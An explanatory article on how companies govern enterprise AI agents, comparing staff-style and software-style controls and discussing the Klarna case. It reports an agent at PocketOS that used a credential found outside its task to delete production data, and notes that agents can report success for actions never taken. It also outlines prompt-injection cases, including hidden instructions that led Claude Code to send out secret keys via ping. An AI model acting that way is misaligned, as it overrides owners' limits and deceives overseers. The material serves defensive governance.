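# Managing AI Agents in Companies: Identity, Data Provenance, Control and Accountability

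## What enterprise agents are and how companies govern staff and software

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans steps, such as updating a record or issuing a refund, and carries them out through tools. A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. Tools connect it to other software. The model writes a request in a fixed format, for instance to look up an order, and an ordinary program runs it and returns the result. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code, sort IT tickets and draft reports. A company that lets an agent act in its systems has to decide whose authority the agent uses, which information it may act on, how to limit behaviour that varies from run to run, and who is accountable for mistakes. Some researchers, consultants and vendors start from how companies manage staff, others start from how companies control software, and others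 treat agents as a new kind of actor that fits neither model.

The word "agent" has no settled definition. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology regulator IMDA, lists common features: agents plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user defines. *Building effective agents* (2024), a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, separates agents from workflows. In a workflow, programmers fix the path in code and the model fills in particular steps, while in an agent, the model directs the process and selects tools as it goes. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which sets standards for online login, applies a similar test: an agent acts on decisions that the model makes while it is running. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software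 and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, excludes language models on their own and systems that only retrieve documents to inform an answer. By any of these tests, an agent makes important choices after the company has finished writing and checking its code. The boundary is loose in practice because most company deployments, according to IMDA, combine fixed rules with some autonomy.

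### A customer-service agent that issues refunds

Suppose an online retailer deploys an agent that can read orders and issue refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for the money back. The model receives this message together with the company's standing instructions to follow the refund policy and pass certain cases to a person. It requests the customer's order history, and the order database returns a record of an $80 kettle delivered nine days ago. It requests the refund policy, and a document store returns the text. The model then produces a refund request for $80, the payment system executes it, and the model writes a confirmation to the customer.

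Nobody programmed that sequence, and the model might have produced a different one if the message had mentioned two orders or a gift card. Anthropic describes agents as typically just a model using tools in a loop, where the result of each step feeds the next. It notes that developers often add a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of rounds.

A chatbot could hold most of the same conversation, but its mistakes have different consequences. Suppose the policy allows refunds for 30 days and the model treats the limit as 90. The chatbot wrongly tells the owner of a two-month-old kettle to expect a refund. The retailer may lose goodwill or money, but an employee still has to process the claim and can catch the mistake. The agent pays the refund without that check. Telang, Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *To Scale AI Agents Successfully, Think of Them Like Team Members*, call the chatbot's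 kind of error content risk and the agent's kind execution risk. The consultancy Bain similarly points out that assistants that draft or summarise hand the work back to a person, and that this handover has itself been an important control.

The agent's error also alters a system of record, which is a company's authoritative database for something such as payroll or customer orders. Other work depends on that database. Finance staff count the refund, the warehouse may expect a returned kettle, and the next employee who opens the order sees a payment that looks legitimate. The retailer also cannot easily recover the money. IMDA lists payments, permanent deletion of data and messages sent to other people as irreversible actions, and suggests that companies require human approval before them.

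How much harm the refund agent could do depends on its action-space and its autonomy, which IMDA treats separately. Its action-space is the range of things its tools and permissions allow it to do. For example, it can corrupt orders only if it has write access to them. Its autonomy is how freely it can decide how to reach its goal. The retailer could have a person approve every step, only significant steps such as payments, or only payments above a set amount. It could also let the agent run and audit the results afterwards. An agent with wide permissions and a person approving each refund therefore poses a different risk from one with narrow permissions and no approver, even if both run on the same model.

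### How companies govern staff

Retailers let staff issue refunds long before AI agents existed, and they had controls on how staff did it. NIST's catalogue of security controls for US government systems describes many of these controls in detail. Private companies follow the catalogue to varying degrees, but most large ones have something similar to each of these controls.

The controls start before an employee's first day of work. FedRAMP, the US programme for approving cloud services, reproduces part of the catalogue on its page *Personnel Security (PS)*. The page requires an organisation to assign a risk level to each position, write security duties into job descriptions, screen people before giving them access, and have them sign access agreements. For the new employee's login, FedRAMP's *Access Control (AC)* requires someone to approve the account and an account manager to look after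 it. The organisation must also monitor the account's use and review it at set intervals.

The login is tied to a role, which limits what the user can do. In an example from Telang and colleagues, a customer-service representative may refund up to $500. If the representative tries to refund more, the system blocks the transaction and sends it to someone else for approval. This limit applies least privilege, the rule that an actor gets only the access its task needs. NIST's *AC-6 Least Privilege* covers both users and "processes acting on behalf of users", so the rule already applies to staff and software.

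For larger sums, companies use separation of duties, which means dividing a sensitive task so that no one can complete it alone. The representative who requests a $2,000 refund cannot also approve it. The NIST catalogue includes a technical version, dual authorisation, in which the system will not run certain commands until two people have approved them.

A manager supervises all this, reviews a sample of the representative's cases and asks about unusual ones. If the representative breaks the rules, the catalogue calls for a formal sanctions process. If the representative moves to another department, the organisation checks which access the new job still needs. When the representative leaves, the organisation disables the account within a set time, revokes the credentials, holds an exit interview and collects company property.

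### How companies govern software

Suppose the retailer had automated refunds ten years ago with an ordinary program. A customer enters an order number on a web page and picks a reason from a menu. The program pays the refund if the order is at most 30 days old and the amount is at most $500.

Those two conditions are the program's specification, and engineers can test against them. They try orders that are 30 and 31 days old, then refunds of $500 and $501. If the program handles these boundary cases correctly, it will keep doing so until someone changes the code or the settings, because the same input produces the same output.

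Companies therefore put much of their effort into controlling change. The catalogue's rule, as Open Security Architecture reproduces it, bars changes to a system until the designated people approve them, and requires the organisation to test, validate and document each change before completing it. FedRAMP's *Change Management* (2026) adds that companies should log changes and, where reasonable, make them by redeploying a version-controlled copy of the software instead of editing the live system. Engineers roll back to an earlier version if a release goes wrong, so FedRAMP's *Configuration Management* requires organisations to keep previous configurations.

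The refund program also needs access to the payment system. It usually logs in through a service account, which is made for a program rather than a person. Several programs often share one account, and engineers often give it broad access so they don't have to revisit permissions whenever a program gains a feature. This practice has long been risky. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post on agent security, traces numerous security incidents to stolen or misused long-lived credentials. But as long as nobody steals the credential, the program's code limits how it uses that access. For example, the account might permit a $5,000 credit, but the program won't issue one because its code has no instruction to do so.

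### What the refund agent does to these controls

Each software control becomes less effective when the agent replaces that program, starting with the specification. The old web page accepted an order number and a menu choice, but the agent accepts whatever the customer sends, which might be a long email, a photograph of the kettle or a forwarded thread with three people in it. South observes that a click or a completed form gives a clear and auditable signal of what the user intends, whereas an agent has to interpret unstructured material to work out both the request and the limits of its authority. Engineers can still write down the refund policy, but they cannot list all the inputs to which the model will have to apply it.

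Testing assumes stable behaviour, but agents are non-deterministic, so the same request can produce different outputs on different runs. If the agent correctly refuses a 31-day-old order once, the retailer knows only how it behaved on that run. Running the case a few hundred times gives a useful failure rate, but this is weaker assurance than the old program offered. The rate can also become outdated. Telang and colleagues point out that a system that passes its tests today may behave differently tomorrow if the model updates, the prompt changes or someone adds new data.

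Some of those changes never reach the people who approve software releases. Bain notes that agents depend on models, tools and connectors that outside firms own and update on their own schedules, sometimes without notice. Inside the retailer, an employee who rewords the refund policy may change what the agent pays without touching any code. Outside updates also make rollback less reliable. The retailer can restore its own earlier configuration, but the agent may still behave differently if the supplier has changed the model.

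The service account also becomes more dangerous because fixed code no longer limits how its broad access is used. Telang and colleagues describe an agent that works through a shared back-end account. The representative's $500 limit does not apply to that account, so the agent might issue a $5,000 credit in a single step. Least privilege, the obvious remedy, requires someone to know in advance what access the task needs. The old program needed access for only one kind of payment, but an agent may try several routes to a goal and, according to NIST, may use data or tools that nobody expected. Booth and colleagues ask industry how to set least privilege for an agent when its required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

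Logs are still useful for agents, but they have gaps. An ordinary log can show that the agent refunded $800 at 14:02, but it may not show which version of the policy the model had read or which line in the customer's email led to the refund. Standard health checks do not help much either, because an agent can run without any technical error and still, as Bain warns, report success for actions it never took.

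Staff controls run into a different problem with agents, because they assume one person whom a manager can question and sanction. When a representative makes an odd refund, the manager can ask why. The answer may be self-serving, but the representative was there, and the manager can press further or compare the answer with what colleagues remember. If the retailer asks an agent the same question, it will get a fluent reply, but that reply is newly generated text and may not match whatever produced the refund. Bain therefore advises companies to verify an agent's actions against the systems it touched and not to rely on the agent's own account.

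Sanctions fail more completely with agents. A human representative cares about their wage, reputation and next job, so the prospect of discipline influences how they behave. The retailer can retrain, restrict or switch off an agent, which may prevent the next bad refund, but the prospect of these measures doesn't deter the agent. Because only people can be disciplined, much of the guidance asks for a human owner, a named person who answers for the agent's work. Bain wants every action to be traceable to the individual who authorised it, while IMDA would also accept an agent identity tied to a department or to a supervising agent.

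Other staff controls also rely on each worker being a single person. A login is meant for one user, but the refund agent may handle hundreds of conversations at once, on behalf of employees with different permissions. Sampling relies on a human pace of work, so that a manager who reviews cases each week finds a bad habit before it has cost much. Separation of duties relies on two independent judgements. If the retailer has a second agent approve the first one's refunds, and both run on the same model and read the same misleading email, they may well make the same mistake.

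When an employee resigns, the company knows to close the account, and the catalogue ties account management to that event. A team may stop using an agent without any such event, leaving a working login that can still issue refunds. IMDA recommends a central register of agents partly so that companies can find and remove identities they no longer need.

These difficulties fall under four headings, which Telang and colleagues call frictions:

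- Identity is the problem of telling which actor issued a refund, and under whose permissions.
- Provenance, which they discuss as "context", is the problem of knowing where the information behind the refund came from, which version it was and how it reached the agent.
- Control is the problem of holding a system whose output varies to limits that must not.
- Accountability is the problem of reconstructing a wrong refund afterwards and settling who answers for it.

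## The case for managing agents like staff

Telang and colleagues argue in *Harvard Business Review* (March 2026) that an agent becomes part of how a company operates once it can change a system of record. Adopting one therefore takes more than adopting subscription software, which most companies could configure and hand to staff with few other changes. They describe a familiar meeting in which an executive overlooks this difference. A vendor demonstrates an agent that sorts tickets and updates records without a hitch, and the executive asks how soon the whole company can have it. Telang and colleagues have found that many agents are ready to act, but "companies are rarely ready to let them".

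Telang, Hydari and Iqbal propose instead that companies manage each agent much as they would a new employee. The agent gets a role, defined authority, approved sources of information and rules for when to pass a case to a person. Someone supervises the agent, and the company keeps records of what it did because the company will have to answer for the agent's actions. Telang and Hydari are information systems academics. Iqbal founded Ejento AI, a "governance-first" platform for agents, so he stands to gain if companies decide that agents need this much governing.

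### A remedy for each friction

The remedy for the identity problem is to give every agent its own credentials and role, limit its permissions to its particular tasks, and log each action under its identity. The representative's $500 refund limit would apply to the agent too. Telang and colleagues add that an agent should not go live if leaders cannot easily explain which identity it uses when it acts. A refund agent that logs in through the retailer's shared payments account would fail this test, because the log would show the same account name for the agent and every other program that uses the account.

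Their example of the provenance problem is a human-resources agent that finds a much-cited policy document from 2022 and uses it to guide managers through a dismissal, although the rules have since changed. The document is real, but an experienced HR manager might have known it was out of date. As a remedy, the company names one authoritative source for each kind of information, such as policies or prices, and records which documents each action relied on. It also treats emails, forms and uploads from outside as possible attacks, because they can be used for prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material an agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. Researchers did this to a Salesforce agent through an ordinary web form in the 2025 ForcedLeak demonstration.

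On control, Telang and colleagues describe a company whose lawyers insisted that its support agent never mention a certain competitor. The agent kept naming the competitor because the company's own help articles included legitimate comparisons with it. When engineers tightened the restrictions, the agent began refusing valid questions. Telang and colleagues conclude that companies should put a validation layer between the model and the systems it acts on, using ordinary rule-based software to check each action an agent proposes before it takes effect. The refund agent would propose a payment, and the layer would check the order's age, the amount and whether the customer had already received a refund. A $5,000 credit would fail the check every time, even if the model's output varied. They also recommend checking one agent's output before another agent treats it as an instruction, since a 2025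 demonstration on ServiceNow's software showed how malicious instructions can spread between agents.

The comparison with staff is loosest here. A manager would talk to a representative who kept exceeding the refund limit. The validation layer is more like the payment system that blocks the representative's transaction, a software control that companies also apply to people. The competitor example also suggests a limit to the remedy, because a program can easily compare $5,000 with $500 but has more trouble telling a useful product comparison from a mention of a competitor that the lawyers would object to.

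On accountability, the article gives the hypothetical example of a procurement agent that summarises suppliers' performance in a company Slack channel. The summary includes confidential contract terms because the agent treated the instruction to "share transparently" as permission to disclose them. The remedy is an audit trail covering the agent's data sources, prompts and tools, and a clear internal owner who monitors the agent. The company needs an owner because it cannot pass responsibility to the software. Air Canada tried a version of this with its chatbot in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, and a tribunal rejected the argument in 2024.

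### The autonomy ladder

Companies can start using agents before they have built all of this. Telang and colleagues propose a four-rung "autonomy ladder", on which an agent gains authority as the company becomes better able to govern it. The rungs differ mainly in execution authority, meaning whether the agent drafts, proposes or acts.

The lowest rung is assistive output. The agent produces drafts, summaries or recommendations, and a person reviews them before sending or acting on them. At the retailer, an employee would give the agent the email about the cracked kettle and get back a draft reply. The employee would still look up the order, decide whether the policy covers it and pay the refund. A bad draft wastes some of the employee's time, or embarrasses the retailer if the employee misses the error.

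The next rung is retrieval with guardrails, in which the agent answers questions from internal information that the company keeps in good order. The refund agent could now read the order database and the current policy, and report that the kettle arrived nine days ago and the policy allows 30 days, but it could not change anything. This rung depends on the clerical work described above. If three versions of the refund policy remain in the document store, the agent may cite the wrong one, and an employee who has stopped checking the policy may act on it.

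On the third rung, supervised actions, the agent prepares the $80 refund in the payment system and a person confirms it before the money moves. The agent needs its own identity by this stage, so that the records show what it proposed and who approved it. The retailer can also use the rejection rate to judge whether the agent is ready to work alone. It isn't ready if staff reject one proposal in 20, but it may be if they reject one in 500, provided they were reading the proposals and not just clicking "approve".

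Bounded autonomy is the top rung. The agent completes the work itself, but only within narrow limits the company has set beforehand. The retailer might let it pay refunds of up to $100 on orders less than 30 days old. The validation layer would enforce both limits, and anything outside them would go to a person. The kettle refund would go through without human involvement, while a refund for a $300 coffee machine would drop back to the third rung. A single agent can therefore be on different rungs for different cases.

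The article tells companies to allow bounded autonomy only after they have proven the earlier controls, but it sets no error rate or trial period that would count as proof, so the retailer has to choose its own. If the agent pays 10,000 refunds a month, an error rate of one in 500 means 20 bad payments a month. Telang and colleagues suggest measuring cycle time, error rates and compliance incidents instead of the number of AI pilots under way. They also advise leaders to separate applications that a company can install with little change from those that require it to redesign its controls. The refund agent belongs in the second group, while a tool that drafts emails belongs in the first.

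### OneDigital and Klarna

The article names two companies as examples of the ladder in use. OneDigital, a benefits consultancy, uses OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud to speed up its consultants' research. The consultants still do the advising, so the deployment sits on the lower rungs. Telang and colleagues think many companies with effective deployments deliberately keep them there.

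Klarna, the buy-now-pay-later company, is their example of bounded autonomy. They note that its assistant handles a large share of customer-service chats alone and passes complex or sensitive cases to people. Klarna launched the assistant, which runs on OpenAI's models, in early 2024. According to the launch announcement (FF News, *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*), it held 2.3 million conversations in its first month and did the work of 700 full-time staff. Customers resolved their requests in under two minutes, down from 11, and repeat inquiries fell by 25%.

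In May 2025 Klarna went back to recruiting people. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that an excessive emphasis on cost had led to "lower quality", Ivanova reported in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (2025). PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* describes a pilot in which people work remotely and log in when they choose, as Uber drivers do. Klarna hoped these workers would eventually replace the few thousand people it used through outsourcing firms.

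Klarna kept the assistant running throughout. Siemiatkowski told the newsletter Big Technology that the headlines about a reversal were wrong and that the assistant was still handling about 1.3 million requests a month. It had also gained new abilities, such as explaining why Klarna had turned a customer down for a service. CX Dive (2025) reported that by November 2025 Klarna estimated the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time staff and had saved the company $60 million.

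Those savings are hard to see in the accounts. Klarna spent $50 million on customer service and operations in the third quarter of 2025, up from $42 million a year earlier. Its active users grew by 32% over the same period, so the cost per user fell by about a tenth. These totals cannot show how much of that fall came from the assistant.

People also disagree about the quality of service. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive that customers had complained of generic answers and that Klarna had lost people with institutional knowledge. She called the company "almost the poster child for bad AI deployment". Klarna replied with figures that put customers' satisfaction with the assistant on a par with their satisfaction with its staff. Both accounts could be true. The assistant gets the easier questions, so an average score that matches the staff's may hide poor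 results on the harder cases that reach it.

Siemiatkowski has since decided to divide customer service between AI and people. In an early 2026 podcast interview summarised by CX Dive, he described AI as the cheap service that everyone gets and human contact as the "VIP experience". Klarna now recruits some of its service workers from among its own customers. He still expects the company to shrink, from about 3,000 employees to fewer than 2,000 by 2030, and told the same podcast that normal departures would be enough to get there, according to Fortune (2026). The assistant's share of chats has risen from two-thirds to 80%, according to WhiteSight's *Klarna Strategy Playbook 2026* (2026). In November 2026, the company began testing another assistant that helps customers with shopping, bookings and returns, as EconoTimes reported in *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group*.

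Klarna's experience supports the advice about escalation. The company successfully automated much of its routine work, but had trouble with the cases that needed a person. Telang and colleagues published almost a year after Klarna changed course but do not discuss the change, although it would have helped this part of their argument. The case offers less support for the rest, because Klarna's public figures cover conversations, minutes and staff equivalents, but not which payments or account changes the assistant can make alone or what checks those actions have to pass. Wilson (2026) points out in *Klarna’s AI Customer Service Roadmap* that even the share of chats that AI completes is ambiguous, because it can include customers who gave up.

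Neither company's experience tests the central claim that separate identities, validation layers and audit trails allow a business to scale up agents that take actions. The article relies on cases like these, published security demonstrations and its authors' experience. It does not compare companies that adopted the controls with companies that didn't. The reasoning behind each remedy may still be sound, and much of it follows from ordinary security practice, but the article doesn't show how much difference the controls make together.

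### Others who make the argument

Fuller (2026), in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, also in *Harvard Business Review*, gives similar advice but focuses on how companies organise work, whereas Telang and colleagues worry more about access and records. He recommends that companies write each agent a job description that sets out its responsibilities and the decisions it may make, assign it a human supervisor, and evaluate it regularly against explicit metrics. The refund agent's description might allow it to pay refunds up to $100 and require it to pass on any complaint that mentions an injury. Writing the description forces managers to decide which tasks should stay with people. Fuller also expects morale to improve, since staff accept agents more readily when managers present them as solutions to concrete workplace frustrations.

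Human-resources organisations have taken up the same idea. i4cp's *Onboard an AI Agent Like an Intern* calls for quarterly reviews of each agent's performance, permissions and training data, and for a manager who is responsible for its results. Scott, in *Deploying Agents Without Onboarding Them Is A Critical Mistake*, written for the HR-software company Workday, asks readers to imagine Bob, a gifted new employee. Bob gets a laptop but no job title, manager, handbook or security badge, so he borrows your badge. Few companies would treat a person this way, but an agent that works through an employee's login is in much the same position.

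Microsoft extends the idea to the whole workforce. It predicts that everyone "from interns to the C-suite" will become an "agent boss" who oversees a group of agents, and that leaders will look for the best ratio of humans to agents for each task. This would turn people who have never supervised anyone into supervisors. The retailer's newest representative might have to judge the work of several refund agents before learning to handle difficult refunds themselves.

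Some vendors have built the approach into products. OpenAI's Frontier, for example, gives agents their own identities and permissions. Bain's advice on traceable actions also borrows from how companies hold staff to account. The agreement among these organisations is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because most of them have something to sell. Microsoft and OpenAI sell agents, Workday sells software for managing workers and would gain a new market if agents were managed the same way, and Bain sells advice on reorganising companies.

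### Management controls and AI-employee framing

Much of this writing conflates two proposals that a company could adopt separately. One is to apply management controls to agents, such as a defined role, limited permissions, a supervisor and regular reviews. The other is to present the agent to staff as a colleague or subordinate (AI-employee framing), for instance by giving it a human name or a place on the organisation chart.

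The retailer could control its agent without presenting it as an employee. It could register the agent as "refund-service-2", give it a separate login and a $100 refund limit, and make the head of customer service accountable for it. If the retailer instead introduced the agent to staff as Rosie, the newest member of the team, but ran it through a shared account with no refund limit, the $5,000 credit would still go through.

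Companies often adopt staff-style controls and staff-style language together. In *What I Learned Onboarding Our AI Project Manager* (2026), the publisher Every describes how its consulting team put two agents, Jean-Claude and Claudette, through a trial period to test whether they could do the work reliably, which is a sensible control. The team also gave them human names and planned to count itself as "four human and three agent employees". It estimates that an earlier agent, Claudie, saves it 15 hours a week, though getting Claudie up to speed proved harder than hiring a person. Larger companies use similar language. According to *How to onboard ‘digital employees’*, a blog post from the software vendor Freshworks, McKinsey has announced 25,000 "digital employees" alongside a human workforce of 40,000, and Ford calls its sales agent Otto an "always-on teammate". Counting agents as employees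 doesn't show what they can access or who checks their work.

Describing agents as staff may help managers find the right control quickly. Most have never written an access policy, but they know not to give an intern the company chequebook. The risk is that people will also expect an agent to notice when something looks odd, remember last week's correction and own up to a mistake, as a colleague would, and may therefore check its work less closely. Wiles and colleagues have studied the effect of this framing experimentally.

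Telang and colleagues write of "digital workers" and "a new kind of workforce", but their remedies do not depend on those words. The validation layer would block the same payments whether the retailer gave its agent a human name or a technical one.

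## The case for governing agents as software that people own

If these remedies work without the language of employment, a company could drop the comparison with staff and govern an agent like any other software it owns. In *Harvard Business Review* in May 2026, Kropp, Bedard and colleagues argued against treating agents as employees, two months after Telang and colleagues had recommended something close to it in the same magazine. Kropp and colleagues accept that leaders have reasons to do so, such as making the technology feel less foreign to workers or signalling ambition to investors, but they object that it moves accountability away from individuals. They rely on a randomised experiment in which some managers checked work less carefully when they believed an "AI employee" had produced it.

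Four of the five authors are current or former members of a research institute at BCG, a consultancy where Kropp is a senior partner. The fifth, Emma Wiles, is at Boston University. Insights@Questrom, a site run by Wiles's business school, summarises their advice as redesigning workflows, governance and oversight so that people stay clearly accountable. Consultancies sell that kind of redesign, so critics of comparing agents to staff can have a commercial interest, just as supporters do.

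### An agent has nothing to lose

The core of the argument is that AI "can't be hired or fired", so "some human person has to be responsible for that process", as Kropp told Rogelberg (2026) in *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*.

Discipline works largely because people anticipate it. They scrutinise their decisions more carefully when they expect someone to evaluate them, according to research cited in *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026). A representative who knows that the manager samples refunds every Friday therefore takes more care, whereas sampling an agent's work only informs whoever maintains the agent. The quarterly performance reviews that i4cp recommends for agents may be worth holding for that information, but they are closer to inspecting equipment than to appraising staff.

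Sanctions can still reach the people who chose the agent's access, approved its launch and can switch it off, and these are also the people who can prevent the next mistake. If everyone blames the agent, they have little reason to fix the problem. Wiles and colleagues use the term "accountability wedge" for this gap between whom people see as responsible and who can bear the consequences. One manager they interviewed said that the company would not withhold a bonus from the AI, but still placed the fault "on the technology" and not on the human. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass reports that when errors occur at another manager's company, people ask why Kevin, an agent there, made a mistake. It would be more useful to ask who let Kevin do the work unchecked.

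A company has to make a manager's responsibility for an agent more explicit than it would for a human team, because only the manager has something to lose when the agent pays a bad refund. Supporters of the staff comparison can answer that managers already take responsibility for their subordinates' mistakes, but a human representative who made the same mistake would have something to lose too.

Wiles and colleagues therefore recommend an accountable human owner for each agent, minimum standards for reviewing high-stakes decisions, and escalation routines that supplement careful checking. In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles sums up the first recommendation as "Every agent is owned by a person". At the retailer, the head of customer service might own the refund agent, and anyone approving a refund over $100 might have to read the customer's email and the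 order record first. They would still have to read both if they asked a colleague for a second opinion.

A company can still give an agent a name. Kropp told Rogelberg that he does not oppose naming agents or putting them on organisation charts, as long as companies know that this changes how people behave and actively manage the change. He and Telang and colleagues both want agents to have clearly defined roles and a responsible person, so their positions are closer than the titles of their two articles suggest. They disagree about whether thinking of the agent as a team member makes that person more careful or less.

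### Controls that apply to any program

Telang and colleagues borrow least privilege from the management of staff, but computer scientists formalised it in the 1970s. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included it in a list of design principles that security engineers still use. The list also includes complete mediation (checking every access to every protected object) and fail-safe defaults (refusing access unless a rule permits it). *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes its proposal for controlling agents as "the application of unchanged principles to this changed setting".

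On this view, the staff analogy adds nothing to the controls. An engineer needs to know which requests the refund agent can send to the payment system, what the logs record, and who may change its configuration. The engineer would ask the same questions about any other program, and can answer them without deciding whether the agent resembles an employee.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, Nvidia, several US universities and two security organisations, develops this position most fully. It proposes that engineers treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. Separate software would allow or refuse each action according to a written policy, without assuming that the model will behave well.

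This conflicts with how companies manage people. A representative with a good record earns more discretion, and the autonomy ladder gives an agent more authority once its controls have proved effective. The researchers accept that a well-behaved model reduces the burden on other defences, but they don't want security to depend on it. An agent that has paid 10,000 refunds correctly may still mishandle the next email if an attacker wrote it to mislead the agent. By their reasoning, the retailer could use the agent's record to decide how many refunds a person must approve, but not to remove the hard limit on payments.

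As evidence, the researchers analyse eleven real attacks on agents and match each to the principles it violated. In all eleven, information went somewhere it should not have, and in at least six, an agent had more access than its task required. In one attack, someone hid instructions in a code file for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to read. The agent then read secret keys from another file and sent them out through "ping", a command for testing a network connection. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but its list of exceptions wrongly included ping. The remedy is to correct that list, which does not require treating the agent as an employee.

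The researchers chose these attacks and classified them afterwards, so the exercise shows that old principles can describe the failures but does not show that companies could easily have applied them. Least privilege is hard to set for an agent because, as *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) puts it, "there is no program" whose needs a developer could list. Reviewing permissions one at a time can also miss risks that come from combining them, according to *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026). For example, a refund agent that cannot read payroll data might still be able to approve another agent's request to read it.

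### Do agents create new faults or inherit old ones?

A related claim is that agents mostly expose weaknesses companies already had. Cosgrove (2026) makes this claim in an opinion piece titled *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*. Convective, a consultancy that modernises old software, explains how this happens in a blog post titled *AI Agents Inherit Ten Years of App Permissions. Audit First*. A team spends two weeks deciding what its new agent may do, then installs it in an application that already has a service account, keys and permissions from other services. The agent runs as that application, so it can reach everything the application can, whatever the team planned. Convective advises companies to list those credentials before they define the agent's job.

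An agent's add-ons can in turn inherit the agent's access. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) examines agents similar to OpenClaw, whose users extend them with packages called skills. A skill that needs only one configuration file can read every file the agent can reach.

An accident at PocketOS, a software company serving car-rental firms, illustrates both the claim and its limits. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes a coding agent whose credentials failed to match while it was working in the company's test environment. The agent searched for another credential, found one in a file unrelated to its task, and used it to delete a storage volume to try to fix the problem. The deletion destroyed the company's production database and its backups, and the founder was still restoring service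 30 hours later.

Two of the faults existed before the agent was involved: someone had left a powerful credential in a file, and the backups were not safe from the same deletion. A careless employee or an intruder could have caused the same damage. But an ordinary script would have stopped with an error when its credentials failed, because nobody would have programmed it to look for others. The agent at PocketOS searched for another credential and used it. Cleaning up old credentials would have prevented this accident, so companies have good reason to start there. That doesn't mean agents rarely create new problems, and neither Cosgrove nor Convective offers a count of incidents that would show what share of problems are new.

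### Formal and real authority

Both sides want a person to approve an agent's important actions, but the right to approve can leave that person with little control. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) gives an economic explanation, which distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority tends to go to whoever has the relevant information. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but a superior who knows little about the options does better to accept the subordinate's proposal than to risk picking something worse. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

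In their model, the superior learns which option is best with probability E and gains B from choosing it. If the superior learns nothing, the subordinate may still have learned about the options, with probability e, and proposes the one the subordinate prefers. The superior expects that option to be worth a fraction α of B, so α measures how closely the two parties' interests match. Before the cost of checking, the superior expects to gain:

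EB + (1 − E)eαB

Checking more, or raising E, therefore adds value at the rate (1 − eα)B. If the subordinate is informed half the time (e = 0.5) and α is 0.8, that rate is 0.6B. If both e and α rise to 0.95, it falls to about 0.1B. As the subordinate gets better, checking adds less value, so a sensible superior checks less and uses the right to refuse less often, though the superior still holds that right.

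An AI agent has no career or private interest to pursue, but α can still stand for how closely its proposals match what the company wants. The manager who approves refunds has even less reason to check than the superior in the model, because the manager spends the time while the retailer bears most of the cost of a bad payment. *Delegation and Verification under AI*, a theoretical paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, models a similar mismatch. In it, workers can rationally delegate too much and check too little even as the AI's success rate improves, and tiny differences in how well they can check may lead to very different behaviour.

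Wiles and colleagues apply the distinction between formal and real authority to managers. Their hypothetical accounts-payable agent, Heath Ledger, matches each invoice to a purchase order, drafts a memo on any discrepancies and recommends whether to pay, but it cannot release the money until a manager signs. If the memo omits a price mismatch, a manager who reads only the memo will probably sign, exercising formal authority over a decision that the agent effectively made.

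Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that shift real authority to subordinates. A manager with 300 refunds to approve in an hour has 12 seconds for each. The retailer could restore some control by sending the manager fewer cases, allowing more time, and showing the original order and policy beside the agent's proposal. Naming an owner is not enough by itself, and People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* warns that the name on an accountability chart "does less than you might think".

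Under this model, companies also have less reason to give formal authority to an agent than to a person. Aghion and Tirole find that delegation encourages subordinates to gather information, because they know the superior cannot overrule them, and makes the job more attractive. Making an AI agent's decision final won't lead it to investigate a refund more thoroughly, and the retailer doesn't have to persuade it to take the job, so the main benefit of giving it the final say is saving the manager's time.

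### What the staff comparison still adds

Supporters of the staff comparison can accept the history of these controls and still object that it leaves out the business decisions. Least privilege helps only if someone has defined the agent's task. A security engineer can enforce a $100 refund limit but may not know whether the limit should be $100 or $300, or whether a person should handle a complaint that mentions an injury. Telang and colleagues want companies to set such thresholds by considering the money, regulation and reputation at stake.

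*How to Manage a Mixed Human AI Team* argues that companies treat the use of agents as a procurement decision when it is a management one. Rice writes that no company would send fifty contractors to its clients without deciding who supervises them and how to check their work. There is little evidence that software teams neglect these questions, though companies do seem to be giving agents freedom faster than they build controls. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, while only 49% can audit every action. But incomplete logs also fail computer security standards, so these figures don't favour either managing agents like contractors or governing them as software.

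Research from the software side offers the staff side better support. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that enforcing a policy does not show that it captures what people intended, and treats this as an open research problem. Someone who understands the business still has to decide what the agent should be allowed to do, and a job description like the one Fuller recommends is a reasonable first draft of that policy.

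It cannot be the final version, because job descriptions rely on the employee to fill in the gaps. The same researchers note that formal policy languages cannot express conditions such as "sensitive" or "harmful", whose meaning depends on context. The retailer can tell a new representative to be generous with regular customers. But before software can enforce that instruction on an agent, someone has to decide how many orders make a customer regular and how many dollars count as generous.

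## The case for treating agents as a third kind of actor

A company that turns a job description into rules for software to enforce is treating an agent partly as an employee and partly as software. Some researchers and security specialists argue that companies have to combine the two approaches, because an agent is neither staff nor ordinary software. It interprets a vague request and chooses how to act on it, as an employee does, but the company can copy it, and a supplier can replace the model inside it overnight.

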